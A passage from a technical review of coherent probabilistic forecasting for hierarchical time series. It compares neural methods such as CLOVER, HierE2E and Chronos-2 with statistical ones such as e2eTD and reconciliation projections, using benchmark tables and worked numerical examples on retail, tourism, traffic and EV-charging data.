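| Australian employment | 7.4 | 10.2 | 17.1 | 7.6 |
| Bay Area traffic | 17.1 | 90.7 | 37.5 | 73.6 |
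| Tourism, smaller set | 63.1 | 74.0 | 76.1 | 70.3 |
| Tourism, larger set | 119.7 | 124.9 | 147.2 | 137.5 |
| Wikipedia page views | 247.5 | 315.8 | 259.2 | 281.6 |
| Favorita | 290.8 | 402.0 | 529.8 | 411.0 |

CLOVER had the lowest error of these four methods on every dataset, though another ARIMA-based method had a lower error on employment, at 6.7. HierE2E was less accurate than the simple baseline on four of the six datasets, so a neural method whose forecasts add up exactly is not always more accurate than summing draws from local models.

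The comparison has some weaknesses. Each dataset has a single test window, and for traffic that window is one day, so CLOVER's largest relative gain comes from one date. Négiar and colleagues copied the DPMN scores from the original paper and reran HierE2E with its published settings. Their score of 17.1 for HierE2E on employment is about a third of the 50.5 that Utkarsh and colleagues found. The two papers may differ in test windows and in how finely they compute the CRPS, but a threefold difference shows that a single published score is weak evidence of a method's performance.

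Two further experiments on the traffic validation data tested parts of the model. Removing the module that mixes information across series raised the error from 24.2 to 61.3. Training on the likelihood instead of the CRPS raised it from 25.9 to 87.9, though a few failed runs account for much of that increase. Traffic suits the mixing module because congestion on one road predicts congestion on the next. CLOVER did relatively badly on the employment data, and Négiar and colleagues suggest that 57 monthly series may be too few to train a large network, or that the module may have found spurious relationships. The first explanation seems more likely, because their settings list a size of zero for the module on that dataset, which suggests that it was switched off.

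### Splitting the total by random proportions

Top-down forecasting also guarantees coherence, and it can produce full distributions if both the total and the proportions are random. *A top-down approach to hierarchically coherent probabilistic forecasting* (Das, Paria and Kong, 2023) uses two separate models. One forecasts the top series and can be a neural network or a traditional autoregression. The other forecasts how each parent series will split among its children at each date. It is a recurrent network with attention, which lets it weigh information from different inputs.

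An earlier version of the work, *Dirichlet Proportions Model for Hierarchically Coherent Probabilistic Forecasting* (2022), models the proportions with a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of positive numbers that sum to 1. The distribution has one parameter α for each child, and a child's average proportion is its α divided by the sum of all the α values. The larger this sum, known as the concentration, the less the proportions vary. To draw values for the children, the software draws a total and a set of proportions, then multiplies the total by each proportion.

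Suppose the total has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the average shares of A and B are 0.6 and 0.4. If the total and the shares are independent, the concentration determines both the uncertainty of the items and their correlation:

| Concentration | Standard deviation of A | Correlation of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.0 | −0.80 |
| 100 | 7.7 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 6.2 | 0.81 |

The two items are negatively correlated when their shares of the total vary a lot, because a larger share for one means a smaller share for the other, and positively correlated when the shares are nearly fixed, because both items then follow the total. However, the model cannot set the correlation and the uncertainty of each item separately without changing the forecast of the total.

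With three or more children, the Dirichlet distribution makes any two shares negatively correlated. If unexpected heat raises the shares of ice cream and cold drinks at the expense of soup, no choice of α can represent this directly. Putting ice cream and cold drinks under a common parent would help, because their combined share could then rise. A Dirichlet share is also never zero, so days without sales need special treatment in training. For the same reason, the forecasts spread small fractions over every slow-moving product.

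Treating the total and the shares as independent is another approximation. Suppose A normally sells 60 units and B 40, but on half of all days an unannounced promotion raises A to 100. The average total is 120 and A's average share is 0.657, which gives a forecast of 78.9 for A instead of the true mean of 80. More data does not reduce this small error. As in any top-down method, an error in the forecast of the total also affects every item below it.

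The method needs a tree, so it does not directly cover grouped hierarchies. Zambon and colleagues' e2eTD, a probabilistic top-down method from 2026, handles them. It produces joint draws for the bottom series and sums them to get every aggregate. They developed it partly because, in their view, existing end-to-end neural models scale poorly, make restrictive assumptions or need special hardware.

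### Normalising flows and graph networks

Normal distributions fit skewed sales badly, and a few factors cannot express every form of dependence. A normalising flow is more flexible. It passes samples from a standard normal distribution through a chain of invertible functions whose parameters the network learns. A single exponential function turns a symmetric distribution into a skewed, positive one, and longer chains can transform several series jointly. Sveçla describes a flow as an optional step in HierE2E, between drawing the samples and projecting them.

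The position of the flow affects training. Because the functions are invertible, a flow has an exact density:

log p(y) = log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂y|

where z is the normal input that produces y, and the last term corrects for stretching. A projection is not invertible, since it maps a three-dimensional space onto a plane, so this formula no longer applies to the final forecasts. The forecaster can then train on draws with the CRPS. Alternatively, the flow can generate only the bottom series, with S adding them up, and the formula still gives the likelihood of the bottom series. In both cases the outputs are continuous, so a flow cannot give a positive probability to a day with exactly zero sales unless the forecaster adds a separate step for zeros.

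Graph networks change how information moves between series. In the one-shop example, the graph has nodes T, A and B, with an edge between the total and each item. Each node starts with a summary of its own history. In every round, it combines this with its neighbours' summaries, using a learned function shared by all nodes. After one round, A has information about T, and after two rounds it also has information about B via T. The forecast for a sparse item can therefore use the clearer pattern of its parent. *DeepHGNN* applies graph networks to hierarchies and makes the forecasts coherent within the same model.

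Passing messages does not by itself make forecasts add up, because the final forecast for each node is still a non-linear function of its own summary. A graph network therefore needs a projection or a bottom-up sum at the end, each of which has the strengths and weaknesses already described.

Cini, Mandic and Alippi proposed in 2023 that when the graph is unknown at the start, a network can learn the groups together with the forecasts. Their network assigns each bottom series to a cluster, treats the sum of each cluster as an aggregate series, and reconciles the forecasts of clusters and members. Training adjusts the assignments to reduce the forecast error. This can help when related series, such as electricity meters in a city, have no official hierarchy. The clusters are meant to improve accuracy and rarely match the departments or regions that someone has to plan for, so planners still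 need the sums over their own groups.

### Making hourly and daily forecasts agree

The same designs work for sums over time. A network that forecasts 24 hourly values and one daily total can project all 25 onto the set where the hourly values add up to the total. Another network can forecast only the hourly values and sum them, or forecast only the daily total and split that total across the hours.

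Rangapuram, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) note in *Coherent Probabilistic Forecasting of Temporal Hierarchies* that companies often use separate models for short-, medium- and long-term planning, and that the resulting forecasts disagree. Their network learns the different time levels together and reconciles them inside the model. *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting Via Latent Mean Encoding* (2025) uses a single network with a separate module for each frequency, such as daily and weekly, and its forecasts need no adjustment afterwards. The paper reports better accuracy than established models on real-world data.

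Coherence over time is easier to combine with a global model than coherence across products or places. Every series has 24 hours in a day, except when the clocks change, so all series share the same small hierarchy. A network that has learned to make one store's hourly forecasts add up to its daily forecast can do the same for a store that opens next year.

### What ties a network to its training hierarchy

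HierE2E, the model by Rangapuram and colleagues, trains one set of parameters on all series, but it differs from the global models that Montero-Manso and Hyndman analysed. Its underlying network, DeepVAR, takes in the whole hierarchy as one vector, so each date provides one training example. In the smaller tourism dataset, which has 89 series and 36 quarters, a global model that reads one series at a time can learn from up to about 3,200 observations, whereas DeepVAR has at most 36 vectors. DeepVAR also has separate input and output weights for each series, so a series added later, such as sales from a new shop, has none until someone retrains the network.

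On Favorita, CLOVER applies one network to 4,036 grocery items, each with its own small hierarchy of 54 stores and their aggregates. It can forecast a new item without new parameters because the store hierarchy stays the same. A new store, however, would change the size of the module that mixes series, and Négiar and colleagues state that all the series in the hierarchy must be available both in training and in use. The factor layer could handle a new store, because a shared decoder could compute the store's loadings from its own history and attributes.

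| Design | Parameters tied to a fixed list of series | New series without retraining | Other hierarchies without retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| HierE2E and ProbHardE2E with DeepVAR | input and output weights of DeepVAR | no | no |
| DPMN and HINT | none in the mixture layer, if all series share one decoder | in principle | any grouping of the same bottom series; others in principle |
| CLOVER | the module that mixes series | new items yes, new stores no | new groupings need a new mixing module |
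| Dirichlet proportions | none, if all families of parent and children share one network | in principle | other trees in principle, grouped hierarchies no |
| Normalising flow over all series | functions that take the whole vector | no | no |
| Graph network | series embeddings or learned cluster assignments, if it uses them | in principle, without embeddings | in principle, with a new projection or summing matrix |
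| Temporal network | weights for each time level, none for each series | yes | other series yes, other time levels no |

In their benchmarks, Négiar and colleagues and Utkarsh and colleagues train and test each network on the same list of series. "In principle" therefore means that the architecture would accept the new data, not that the forecasts would be accurate. A network would also have no history from which to estimate a new series' scale and its dependence on the other series.

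New groupings of known series are safer to forecast. DPMN, like any bottom-up model, can forecast them immediately, whereas HierE2E would need a new output for each new aggregate. Sharing information between series makes this flexibility harder to keep. On the traffic data, the module that ties CLOVER to a fixed list of roads also cut its error by more than half.

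## Very large and changing hierarchies

Researchers test most coherent neural networks on hierarchies of a few dozen to a few hundred series. A retailer may have hundreds of thousands of series, and the set changes as it adds and drops products and stores.

*Dirichlet Proportions Model for Hierarchically Coherent Probabilistic Forecasting* reports that HierE2E, the network that projects its own draws, beat every statistical method in the comparison on three of four small datasets. On a reduced version of M5 with 3,060 series, however, its average scaled CRPS (lower is better) was 0.159, against 0.119 for ARIMA models with a top-down split and 0.097 for the paper's own network. The paper suggests that HierE2E is difficult to train at this size because it takes thousands of series as input at once, which requires a huge input layer.

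### Small batches and whole families

Global networks are usually trained on small random batches of series. The average forecast loss over a batch estimates the average over all series, but a coherence term can be computed only if the batch contains a parent and all its children. If a batch holds 1,024 of M5's 42,840 series, the chance that it contains the company total and all three state totals is about one in three million.

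Pakhle mixes series and time steps in each batch so that bottom and aggregate series get balanced training, but the penalty still sums over all children of each parent. The number of forecasts the penalty needs depends on which series each aggregate is compared with. Cristian and colleagues compare every aggregate with its bottom series, which takes 30,490 forecasts for M5's company total, while comparing that total with the states takes only three. Graph networks have a similar problem even without a penalty because they pass information between series. Paria and colleagues note that these networks often need batches about as large as the whole set of series.

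One solution is to sample whole families. In the Dirichlet model, each batch holds one parent and all its children, over several time windows. The sums are exact, but each update reflects only one family, so successive gradients vary more than with random batches. Family sampling also changes how often each level appears in training. The reduced M5 hierarchy has 11 families, four of which contain no individual products. If training draws all families equally often, more than a third of the batches contain only aggregates, which make up 0.4% of the series. Weights in the loss can correct this imbalance if it is unwanted.

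A family of 3,049 products may not fit in memory, but the software can still compute the exact gradient of a squared penalty, because the penalty depends on the children's forecasts only through their sum. The software first forecasts the children in chunks, keeps only the total, and computes the gap between that total and the parent's forecast. It then forecasts each chunk again and computes that chunk's gradient, treating the gap as a fixed number. This requires forecasting every child twice, and the network's parameters have to stay the same until the last chunk is done.

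The alternative is to estimate the sum from a subset. Suppose a parent has m children whose forecasts have standard deviation s across the family. Drawing n of them at random and multiplying their sum by m/n gives the right total on average, with a standard error of

m s √(1/n − 1/m)

For a store with 3,049 products, an average forecast of one unit per product per day and s = 2, a sample of 100 products gives a standard error of about 600 units, or 20% of the store's sales. That would be far larger than most coherence errors. Reducing it to 1% would require sampling 2,833 products.

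Squaring the estimated gap adds a bias equal to the square of the estimate's standard error. If the true gap is 5% of sales, this bias is about 15 times the true squared gap. Training can reduce the bias by making the children's forecasts more alike, so the penalty would pull every product's forecast towards the store average.

Multiplying two gaps estimated from independent samples removes this bias but not the noise. A better method is to store the latest forecast for every product and use the sample only to estimate how much their sum has changed since. If the changes have a standard deviation of 0.1 units instead of 2, the standard error falls from 600 units to 30.

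### Matrices that do not fit in memory

Reconciliation with a full error covariance matrix also takes a lot of memory. For M5, the matrix has 42,840² entries, about 1.8 billion, and needs 14.7 GB in double precision. The version of Favorita that Zambon and colleagues use has about 310,000 series, so its matrix would need 768 GB. For the 5 million products at bol, the online retailer, it would need 200 TB. Using the matrix's symmetry would halve these figures.

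The summing matrix S is much easier to store, because its 365,880 non-zero entries take up only about 4.4 MB. But reconciliation with a sparse S still takes a lot of computation and memory. Sprangers and colleagues point out that even OLS, which needs no covariance estimate, requires inverting a matrix with one row and column for each aggregate. M5 has 12,350 aggregates, and with standard methods, doubling that number makes the inversion take eight times as long. The resulting G is generally dense, so for M5 it would fill another 10.4 GB.

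Software can solve sparse equations instead of computing the inverse explicitly, but the running time still grows quickly. Zambon and colleagues ran WLS this way, starting from simple seasonal forecasts. The whole method took about half a minute on M5 and 40 minutes on Favorita, which has 12 times as many aggregates.

Moretti, Alippi and Cini (2026), in *Learning to Forecast on Multiple Spatiotemporal Hierarchies*, replace the projection with a rule that works down a tree one family at a time. For sums, it amounts to

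ỹᵢ = ŷᵢ + (wᵢ / w_p) (ỹ_p − Σⱼ ŷⱼ)

where ỹ_p is the parent's final forecast, the ŷ are the children's base forecasts, and w counts the bottom series in each. Each child receives a share of the gap in proportion to its number of bottom series. For base forecasts of 100 for the total T, 45 for item A and 40 for item B, the rule gives 100, 52.5 and 47.5. Time and memory grow only in proportion to the number of series.

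The rule never changes the forecast at the top, so it has the same weakness as top-down forecasting. A network trained with the rule can partly adapt, because its loss is computed on the final forecasts. On four datasets of traffic, air quality and weather, Moretti and colleagues found that the rule gave bottom-level errors 0.1% to 2% lower than the OLS projection did. Except on the weather data, these differences were within the variation between runs, so the rule's main benefit is speed.

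### New, closed and reclassified series

Moretti and colleagues need a fast rule because they give the network a different hierarchy at every training step. Real hierarchies also change, though more slowly. *Iterative Trace Minimization for the Reconciliation of Very Short Hierarchical Time Series* (2024) explains that companies split product categories as markets grow and report revenue in more detail as their organisation develops. The aggregates then have longer histories than their parts. Estimating a covariance matrix from only the dates that all series share discards the extra history.

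Reclassifying an item causes jumps in category sales that have nothing to do with demand. Suppose a snack that sells 50 units a day moves from a category selling 500 to one selling 200. Sales fall by 10% in the first category and rise by 25% in the second, although customers buy the same things as before. If the item's history is available, the forecaster can recompute both categories' histories by multiplying the old bottom-level series by the new summing matrix S. The forecaster also needs to recompute past forecast errors by forecasting the revised category series again from earlier dates.

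New products cause a similar distortion. Zambon and colleagues note that many bottom series begin with zeros because the product was not yet on sale, so the aggregates seem to grow. They give each aggregate's model an extra input, the number of bottom series in that aggregate that have recorded at least one sale.

Correct forecasts can appear incoherent when a child series is missing. If T is 100 and includes a third item for which the network has no forecast, forecasts of 45 for A and 40 for B may all be correct, but a penalty or projection will still change them. If the network keeps forecasting sales for a closed store, the store forecasts will instead add up to more than the correct total.

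In bottom-up forecasting, most of these changes can be handled by editing S. A network that also uses the aggregates has to work with groupings that were not in its training data. To prepare for this, Moretti and colleagues train one network, with shared parameters, on thousands of randomly generated groupings of sensors. They tested it on road traffic in Greater Los Angeles, using separate parts of the road network for training and testing. Its mean absolute error was 21.2 with random groups and 21.4 with groups of nearby sensors, compared with 22.4 for the same type of network trained on one fixed hierarchy.

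This is direct evidence that one network can forecast new series under new groupings. However, the scores cover only the bottom level, and the network averages its forecasts over several groupings, which can lower the error by itself. On another traffic dataset, training on more groupings still helped without that averaging. The groups were sensor clusters created for training, so the result may not carry over to a retailer's departments and regions.

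### Charging stations that open and close

*Probabilistic Forecasting of Electric Vehicle Charging in a Time-Varying Hierarchical Infrastructure* (Principato, Amara-Ouali and colleagues, 2026) studies a hierarchy whose active part changes from day to day as new charging stations open and others close for repairs or for good. The data cover daily energy use at 1,398 public stations in Scotland, with totals for 32 local authorities and the whole country, making 1,431 series.

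The study's refined projection, rOLS, removes inactive stations from the summing matrix each day and then applies OLS to the rest. In the paper's example, a region has three stations and the second is closed:

| | Station 1 | Station 2 (closed) | Station 3 | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual demand | 26 | 0 | 32 | 58 |
| Base forecasts | 20 | 20 | 30 | 65 |
| OLS | 18.75 | 18.75 | 28.75 | 66.25 |
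| rOLS | 25 | 0 | 35 | 60 |

The station forecasts sum to 70, five more than the region's 65, so OLS lowers the station forecasts and raises the regional one. Without the closed station, the station forecasts sum to 50, so OLS raises them and lowers the regional forecast.

Principato and colleagues tested both projections on about six months of 2024. Their base forecasts averaged several models, including one global model for all stations and one for all local authorities. Across the hierarchy, OLS made the forecasts worse and rOLS made them better. OLS is guaranteed to reduce the total squared error over all series, including closed stations, but the study scores each series only on its active days, so the guarantee does not apply to its scores. In the example, OLS reduces the squared error over all four series from 489 to about 483, but raises it from 89 to 131 over the three that are scored.

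Closures also affect prediction intervals. The study uses conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from past errors on data not used for training. Under rOLS, a closed station has a forecast and an error of zero, and these zero errors make the intervals too narrow when the station reopens. At one Glasgow station that reopened after a long closure, 90% intervals contained the actual demand on only 9% of active days. The table compares four ways of using past errors.

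| Past errors used for the interval | Stations with at least 90% coverage | Stations with at least 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 38.1% | 67.7% |
| Days when the station was active | 56.2% | 93.6% |
| The same, adjusting the target after each hit or miss | 57.6% | 98.0% |
| Errors recalculated with the closures of both days | 73.6% | 90.8% |

The last method estimates what the error on a past day would have been if only the stations active on both that day and the forecast day had been open. It was the most reliable when few nearby stations were active, but gave the widest intervals on average at all four locations the study examines closely. It also needs a projection for each pair of past day and forecast day. That is feasible with 1,431 series, but on M5 each dense projection would take up 14.7 GB.

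An operator would probably see smaller gains, because Principato and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows in advance which stations will be active. They label a station inactive on any day with zero demand, so an open rural station that happens to have no customers counts as inactive, even though nobody could know beforehand that it would have none. Planned closures are a more realistic use of the method.

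### Forecasting 0.3% of the series

Zambon and colleagues avoid most of the cost of a large hierarchy by forecasting very little of it. Their method, e2eTD, has five steps:

1. Choose a small set of aggregates that together cover every bottom series. For M5 these are the nine levels down to departments within stores, 154 series or 0.36% of the total. For Favorita they are 848 series, or 0.28%.
2. Forecast each one separately with exponential smoothing, adding inputs such as holidays and promotions.
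3. Reconcile these forecasts as normal distributions, and draw joint samples for the lowest chosen level. Round the draws to whole numbers and replace negative values with zero.
4. Split each draw downwards at random until it reaches the bottom series.
5. Sum the bottom series to get every aggregate.

The fourth step is new. It divides the 416 products in one department of one M5 store into two groups of 208, then into four of 104, and so on down to single products. At each division, it estimates how the sales of the two halves vary together. Each half gets a Poisson or negative binomial distribution, and a Plackett copula joins the two distributions. The copula's single parameter is set using the rank correlation between the halves' past sales. Sales from 28 days ago count half as much as today's.

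Suppose a draw assigns two units to a pair of products whose average sales are 1 and 3. The method lists the possible splits, (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0), and weights each by its probability in the joint distribution. If the products are independent and Poisson, the probabilities are 56%, 38% and 6%. Each draw keeps its number throughout, so the 17th draw for every department belongs to the same simulated future. The final forecasts are non-negative whole numbers that add up exactly, and the method does not require a covariance matrix for all the series.

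The method assumes that the relation between products is stable over the forecast period. If one product goes on promotion, the department's forecast may rise, but the product's expected share of that total does not. Forecasts for new products also start too low. If the zeros before a launch count as history, a product that has sold four units a day for 28 days gets an estimated average of about two. However, the method has no trained network to update when the hierarchy changes, and it estimates everything again in minutes.

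### The comparison with a neural network

Zambon and colleagues compared e2eTD with five other coherent methods on the last 28 days of each dataset. One is HINT, the neural framework that gives all series a joint mixture distribution. Another, the fixed-share method, splits average forecasts by past proportions and treats products as independent. Two others use past sales as the forecast distribution. The score is a pinball loss averaged over nine quantiles and scaled by the error of a naive forecast, with series weighted by dollar sales on M5 and equally on Favorita.

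| Method | M5, all levels | M5, company | M5, product | M5, product in store | Favorita, all levels | Favorita, product in store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e2eTD | 0.164 | 0.074 | 0.323 | 0.272 | 0.183 | 0.231 |
| Fixed shares | 0.215 | 0.122 | 0.386 | 0.306 | 0.236 | 0.242 |
| HINT | 0.283 | 0.268 | 0.312 | 0.289 | 0.277 | 0.504 |
| Seasonal naive with WLS | 0.300 | 0.241 | 0.395 | 0.410 | 0.251 | 0.375 |
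| Past sales, same weekday | 0.436 | 0.509 | 0.429 | 0.310 | 0.196 | 0.244 |
| Past sales, all days | 0.450 | 0.502 | 0.438 | 0.312 | 0.215 | 0.238 |

e2eTD had the lowest average loss on both datasets. HINT was better for M5 products summed over all stores (0.312 against 0.323), but not for products in single stores. In the M5 competition for probabilistic forecasts, e2eTD would have ranked 11th of 892 teams, so better forecasts of the same data exist.

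With one part of the method removed at a time, omitting reconciliation in step 3 raised the average loss by 8.8% on M5 and 7.3% on Favorita. Leaving out inputs such as holidays raised it by 18.3% on M5 but only 0.7% on Favorita. Dropping the copula and treating the two halves of each split as independent raised the loss by 4.7% on Favorita but slightly lowered it on M5, so the copula is not essential there. The product-level loss on M5 fell to 0.314, almost the same as HINT's.

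The comparison is weaker evidence about neural networks in general. Zambon and colleagues included only methods that could handle both datasets on a laptop, which excluded HierE2E and the Dirichlet model. HINT ran for about two minutes on M5 and four on Favorita, using a laptop graphics card with 4 GB of memory. e2eTD took about four minutes on M5 and 17 on Favorita without a graphics card. They gave HINT the same extra inputs as e2eTD and replaced its normal mixture with a Poisson mixture, which did much better on M5 in early tests.

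HINT's poor result on Favorita looks more like a failed fit than a limit of neural forecasting. For products in single stores, its loss was more than twice that of repeating the distribution of past sales. Zambon and colleagues suggest that the network had too many series and too little history, since the training data cover only 227 days. At the top of M5, HINT's design may also contribute to the error, because ten Poisson scenarios leave gaps in the forecast for a large total however long the network trains.

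The experiment shows that good coherent forecasts for 310,000 series do not require a neural network, and that a network with a standard setup and a few minutes of training can do much worse than simpler methods. It did not test HINT after hours of training and tuning, or in other months. Each dataset has a single test period, and the M5 rankings changed considerably when Ma and Fildes tried other weeks. e2eTD can also use neural networks, since its second step accepts any probabilistic forecast. A global network could forecast the 154 aggregates, and the random splits could then produce forecasts for the other 42,686 series.

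## Pretrained models that read the whole hierarchy

A pretrained forecasting model has fixed parameters. A forecaster can apply it to a new shop without further training by passing in each item's recent sales. The model was not trained on this shop's hierarchy, and the models described here have no input for a summing matrix, so they can only infer the sums from the sales histories.

A model that reads one series at a time forecasts the total T without the histories of items A and B, so it cannot infer how the three series are related. Ansari and colleagues compared ten pretrained models in 2025, and five of them, including Google's TimesFM-2.5, accepted only a single series. Their own model, Chronos-2, can read a whole hierarchy at once.

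### Group attention

Chronos-2 produces a forecast in five steps:

1. It subtracts each series' historical mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies a log-like transform.
2. It cuts each history into patches of 16 consecutive values and turns every patch into a vector. The future gets patches of its own, which are empty unless the forecaster supplies known values such as planned promotions.
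3. Time attention updates each patch's vector with a weighted average of vectors from the same series.
4. Group attention updates it with a weighted average of vectors from all series in the same group, taken at the same patch position.
5. After several rounds of steps 3 and 4, a final layer turns the future patches into 21 quantiles for each date, and the software reverses step 1.

Only step 4 moves information between series. The forecaster controls this step by giving each series a group number. The model forecasts all the series jointly if they share a number, and separately if each has its own. For each new dataset, the network computes the averaging weights from the vectors, and the order of the series doesn't matter. The same set of parameters can therefore be used for a hierarchy of any shape.

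Step 1 makes the sums harder to find. Take again the uncorrelated items A and B with standard deviations of 12 and 16, and their total T with 20. Let a, b and t be the standardised values. Then T = A + B becomes

t = 0.6a + 0.8b

because 12/20 is 0.6 and 16/20 is 0.8. The model does not receive the standard deviations. It has to infer both coefficients from the histories, and the log-like transform bends even this linear relation.

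Attention weights sum to 1, while these coefficients sum to 1.4, so a later layer would have to multiply the weighted average by 1.4. This factor differs between hierarchies. For a total of 304 equally variable series, it is 1 if the series are perfectly correlated and 17.4 if they are uncorrelated.

Two dates with different sales patterns are enough to solve for two coefficients, so the information is still in the data. But the national total in the larger tourism dataset is the sum of 304 bottom series, and there are only 228 months of data to solve for 304 coefficients. The model could reduce these to seven by treating the country as the sum of its seven states, but the input doesn't mark which series are states.

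### Training on artificial sums

All the real series in the training data of Chronos-2 are univariate. The model learned about relations between series only from synthetic data, which Ansari and colleagues made by generating separate series and then mixing them. Some mixtures introduce delays, so that one series follows another. Others combine values from the same date, often by multiplying them by a random matrix. One type of matrix keeps the input series and adds new series that are sums of them. The training data therefore includes sums, but no term in the loss rewards forecasts that add up.

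The synthetic groups had 2 to 32 series. Ansari and colleagues report that joint forecasting still helps with up to about 256 series, and beyond that they recommend splitting the group or fine-tuning. A Walmart store with 3,049 products is far over this limit. Synthetic relations may also differ from real ones. *RMISC* (2026), which presents a large collection of real multivariate series, describes this gap as a general weakness of current models.

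Ansari and colleagues retrained the model without the same-date mixtures to see what each kind of data contributed. Its skill score on fev-bench, a benchmark with many multivariate tasks, fell from 0.469 to 0.449. This test removed every kind of same-date relation at once and measured accuracy, so it doesn't show how the artificial sums affect coherence.

### The experiment on Australian tourism

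Ansari and colleagues forecast both versions of the tourism data with every series in its own group and then with all series in one group. They forecast 8 quarters ahead on the smaller version and 12 months ahead on the larger one. For each aggregate i and each forecast date, the coherence error is

|(S b̂)ᵢ − ŷᵢ| / |ŷᵢ|

where b̂ holds the bottom forecasts and ŷᵢ is the direct forecast of the aggregate. As mentioned earlier, joint forecasting cut the mean of this error over all aggregates and dates from 3.8% to 2.0% on the smaller version and from 15.2% to 4.4%, or by 71%, on the larger one.

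Every aggregate counts equally in this mean, so business trips to one small zone count as much as all travel in Australia. A direct forecast close to zero can also produce a very large percentage. Some of the fall from 15.2% to 4.4% may come from a few small series. The paper defines the measure with mean forecasts, but Chronos-2 outputs only quantiles. Part of the remaining error may therefore come from medians, since the medians of several series need not add up to the median of their total.

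The joint forecasts still did not add up, so Ansari and colleagues made them coherent with a bottom-up method. They drew a random number between 0 and 1, took each bottom series' forecast at that quantile level, and summed these forecasts using S. They repeated this 100 times and computed the quantiles of each aggregate from the draws.

They do not state whether all series in a draw share the same random number. The total in the example has a standard deviation of 28 if they share one, because all series then rise and fall together, and 20 if each series has its own. Neither choice uses any dependence between the series that group attention may have detected.

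After this step, Chronos-2 in joint mode had the lowest median quantile loss on both datasets (0.56 and 0.60), ahead of exponential smoothing and ARIMA with the same bottom-up step, and of HierE2E, the network that projects its own draws. This is a good result for a model that was not trained on the data, but the median reflects little of the performance at the upper levels. Bottom series make up 56 of the 89 series in one dataset and 304 of the 555 in the other, and the way the draws are combined does not affect the quantiles of these series. HierE2E is also a modest baseline, since it did worse than summed draws from ARIMA on both tourism datasets in the tests by Négiar and colleagues.

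The bottom-up step ignores the direct forecasts of the aggregates, so reading the whole hierarchy jointly can improve the final forecasts only by improving the bottom-level forecasts.

### Does attention learn the sums?

Ansari and colleagues conclude in a figure caption that group attention "implicitly learns the aggregation structure", but in the text they say only that it captures aspects of that structure. At least two other explanations would fit the same numbers.

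The simplest explanation is that joint forecasts are more accurate. The gap between a total and its parts comes entirely from forecast errors, so halving every error would halve the gap. But greater accuracy is very unlikely to be the whole explanation. On fev-bench, group attention improved the skill score by 4.1 points, which corresponds to a reduction in error of about 6% to 7%. The gain on tourism may have been larger, but a 71% smaller gap would require either far better forecasts or a change in how the errors relate to one another.

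A shared pattern could cause such a change. If the same two items have means of 60 and 50 but a correlation of 0.8, T has a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 26.6. The first row below shows separate forecasts that imply different strengths for the coming season. In the second row, the model has detected that the series move together and forecasts the same standardised value for all three.

| Standardised forecasts of A, B and T | A | B | A + B | T | Coherence error |
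|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1.3 and 0.6 | 72 | 70.8 | 142.8 | 126.0 | 13% |
| 1, 1 and 1 | 72 | 66 | 138 | 136.6 | 1% |

The error almost disappears, even though producing the second set of forecasts doesn't require knowing that T is the sum of A and B. This explanation is plausible for tourism series because they share strong seasonal patterns. It would work much less well for series that move independently.

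*Pooling Helps, Learned Weighting Hurts In-Context* (Fore, Inder and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence on what group attention does in general. They changed the attention weights of the trained Chronos-2 model without retraining it. One setting gave every series in a group the same weight. Another kept the learned weights but shuffled which of the other series received them. They tested groups of eight stations from five sensor networks, each with two lengths of history. The table averages their results for stations observed over the same period. Each figure is the reduction in error added by that step, as a percentage of the error without group attention.

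| Networks | Equal weights | Shuffled weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tide gauges (2 networks) | 5.3 | 2.2 | 6.4 |
| Climate stations and electricity load (3 networks) | 2.2 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

Outside the tidal data, nearly all the benefit of group attention came from averaging with equal weights. Equal weights send every series the same message from the group, which cannot single out the children of a particular parent. Much of the benefit therefore does not depend on knowing which series belong together. But these stations are not sums of one another, so there was no aggregation structure for the learned weights to capture. Hierarchies might resemble the tidal networks, where the choice of weights mattered a great deal.

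The same intervention, giving all series equal attention weights, would be a good test on the tourism data. If it also brought the coherence error down to about 4.4%, attention would not need to identify parents and children. Another test would put all aggregates in one group and all bottom series in another. Each series could still learn from many related series, but no aggregate would share a group with the bottom series it sums. A third test would add unrelated series to the hierarchy, or replace the real totals with sums of randomly chosen regions. Ansari and colleagues compared only fully separate and fully joint forecasts, so their results cannot distinguish between the explanations.

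The joint forecasts of Chronos-2 still did not add up, even though an ordinary regression on the histories of T, A and B would recover T = A + B exactly.

### Simple relations that pretrained models miss

Two sets of tests from 2026 examined whether pretrained models use relations that should be easy to find. In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto a second series, an exact copy of the target shifted in time to reveal its future values. This barely helped on random walks. The error of Chronos-2 relative to repeating the last value fell only from 1.02 to 0.98, although copying the second series would have given an almost perfect forecast.

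They also compared Chronos-2 with DLinear, a linear model with 840 parameters that they trained for a few minutes on each dataset. The first dataset has water flow at two points on the Delaware River, where changes upstream arrive downstream about 14 hours later. The second is an artificial task in which the extra series contained future Nvidia share prices. The figures are scaled absolute errors.

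| Data | Model | Target series only | With the leading series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware River | Chronos-2 | 7.16 | 6.74 |
| Delaware River | DLinear | 8.82 | 6.69 |
| Nvidia shares | Chronos-2 | 10.56 | 9.90 |
| Nvidia shares | DLinear | 11.29 | 4.29 |

Fine-tuning Chronos-2 on random series paired with copies that lead them reduced its errors by 17% to 24%, so the architecture can represent lead-lag relations at least in part. Fine-tuning on all the test patterns together brought only small gains.

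Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence*, tested five recent models: Chronos-2, TimesFM-3, TiRex-2, t₀ and CITRAS-FM. Their results for Chronos-2 were partly better. When the target was white noise copied from another series with a delay of 8 or 16 steps, access to that series greatly improved Chronos-2's forecasts but barely helped the other four. A sparse linear regression fitted to the same histories predicted the target almost exactly. Ansari and colleagues say Chronos-2 handles delays of up to about 30 steps best. The river's 14-hour delay is within that range, so its length does not explain the weak result there.

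Another experiment by Choi and colleagues is closer to a hierarchy. Several noisy series reflected one hidden state, as sales in many shops might reflect the same demand. Each additional series contained new evidence about the target. TimesFM-3 kept improving as they added series, but Chronos-2's average gain peaked at an intermediate number of series and then declined. A statistical model fitted to the same histories came close to the theoretical optimum.

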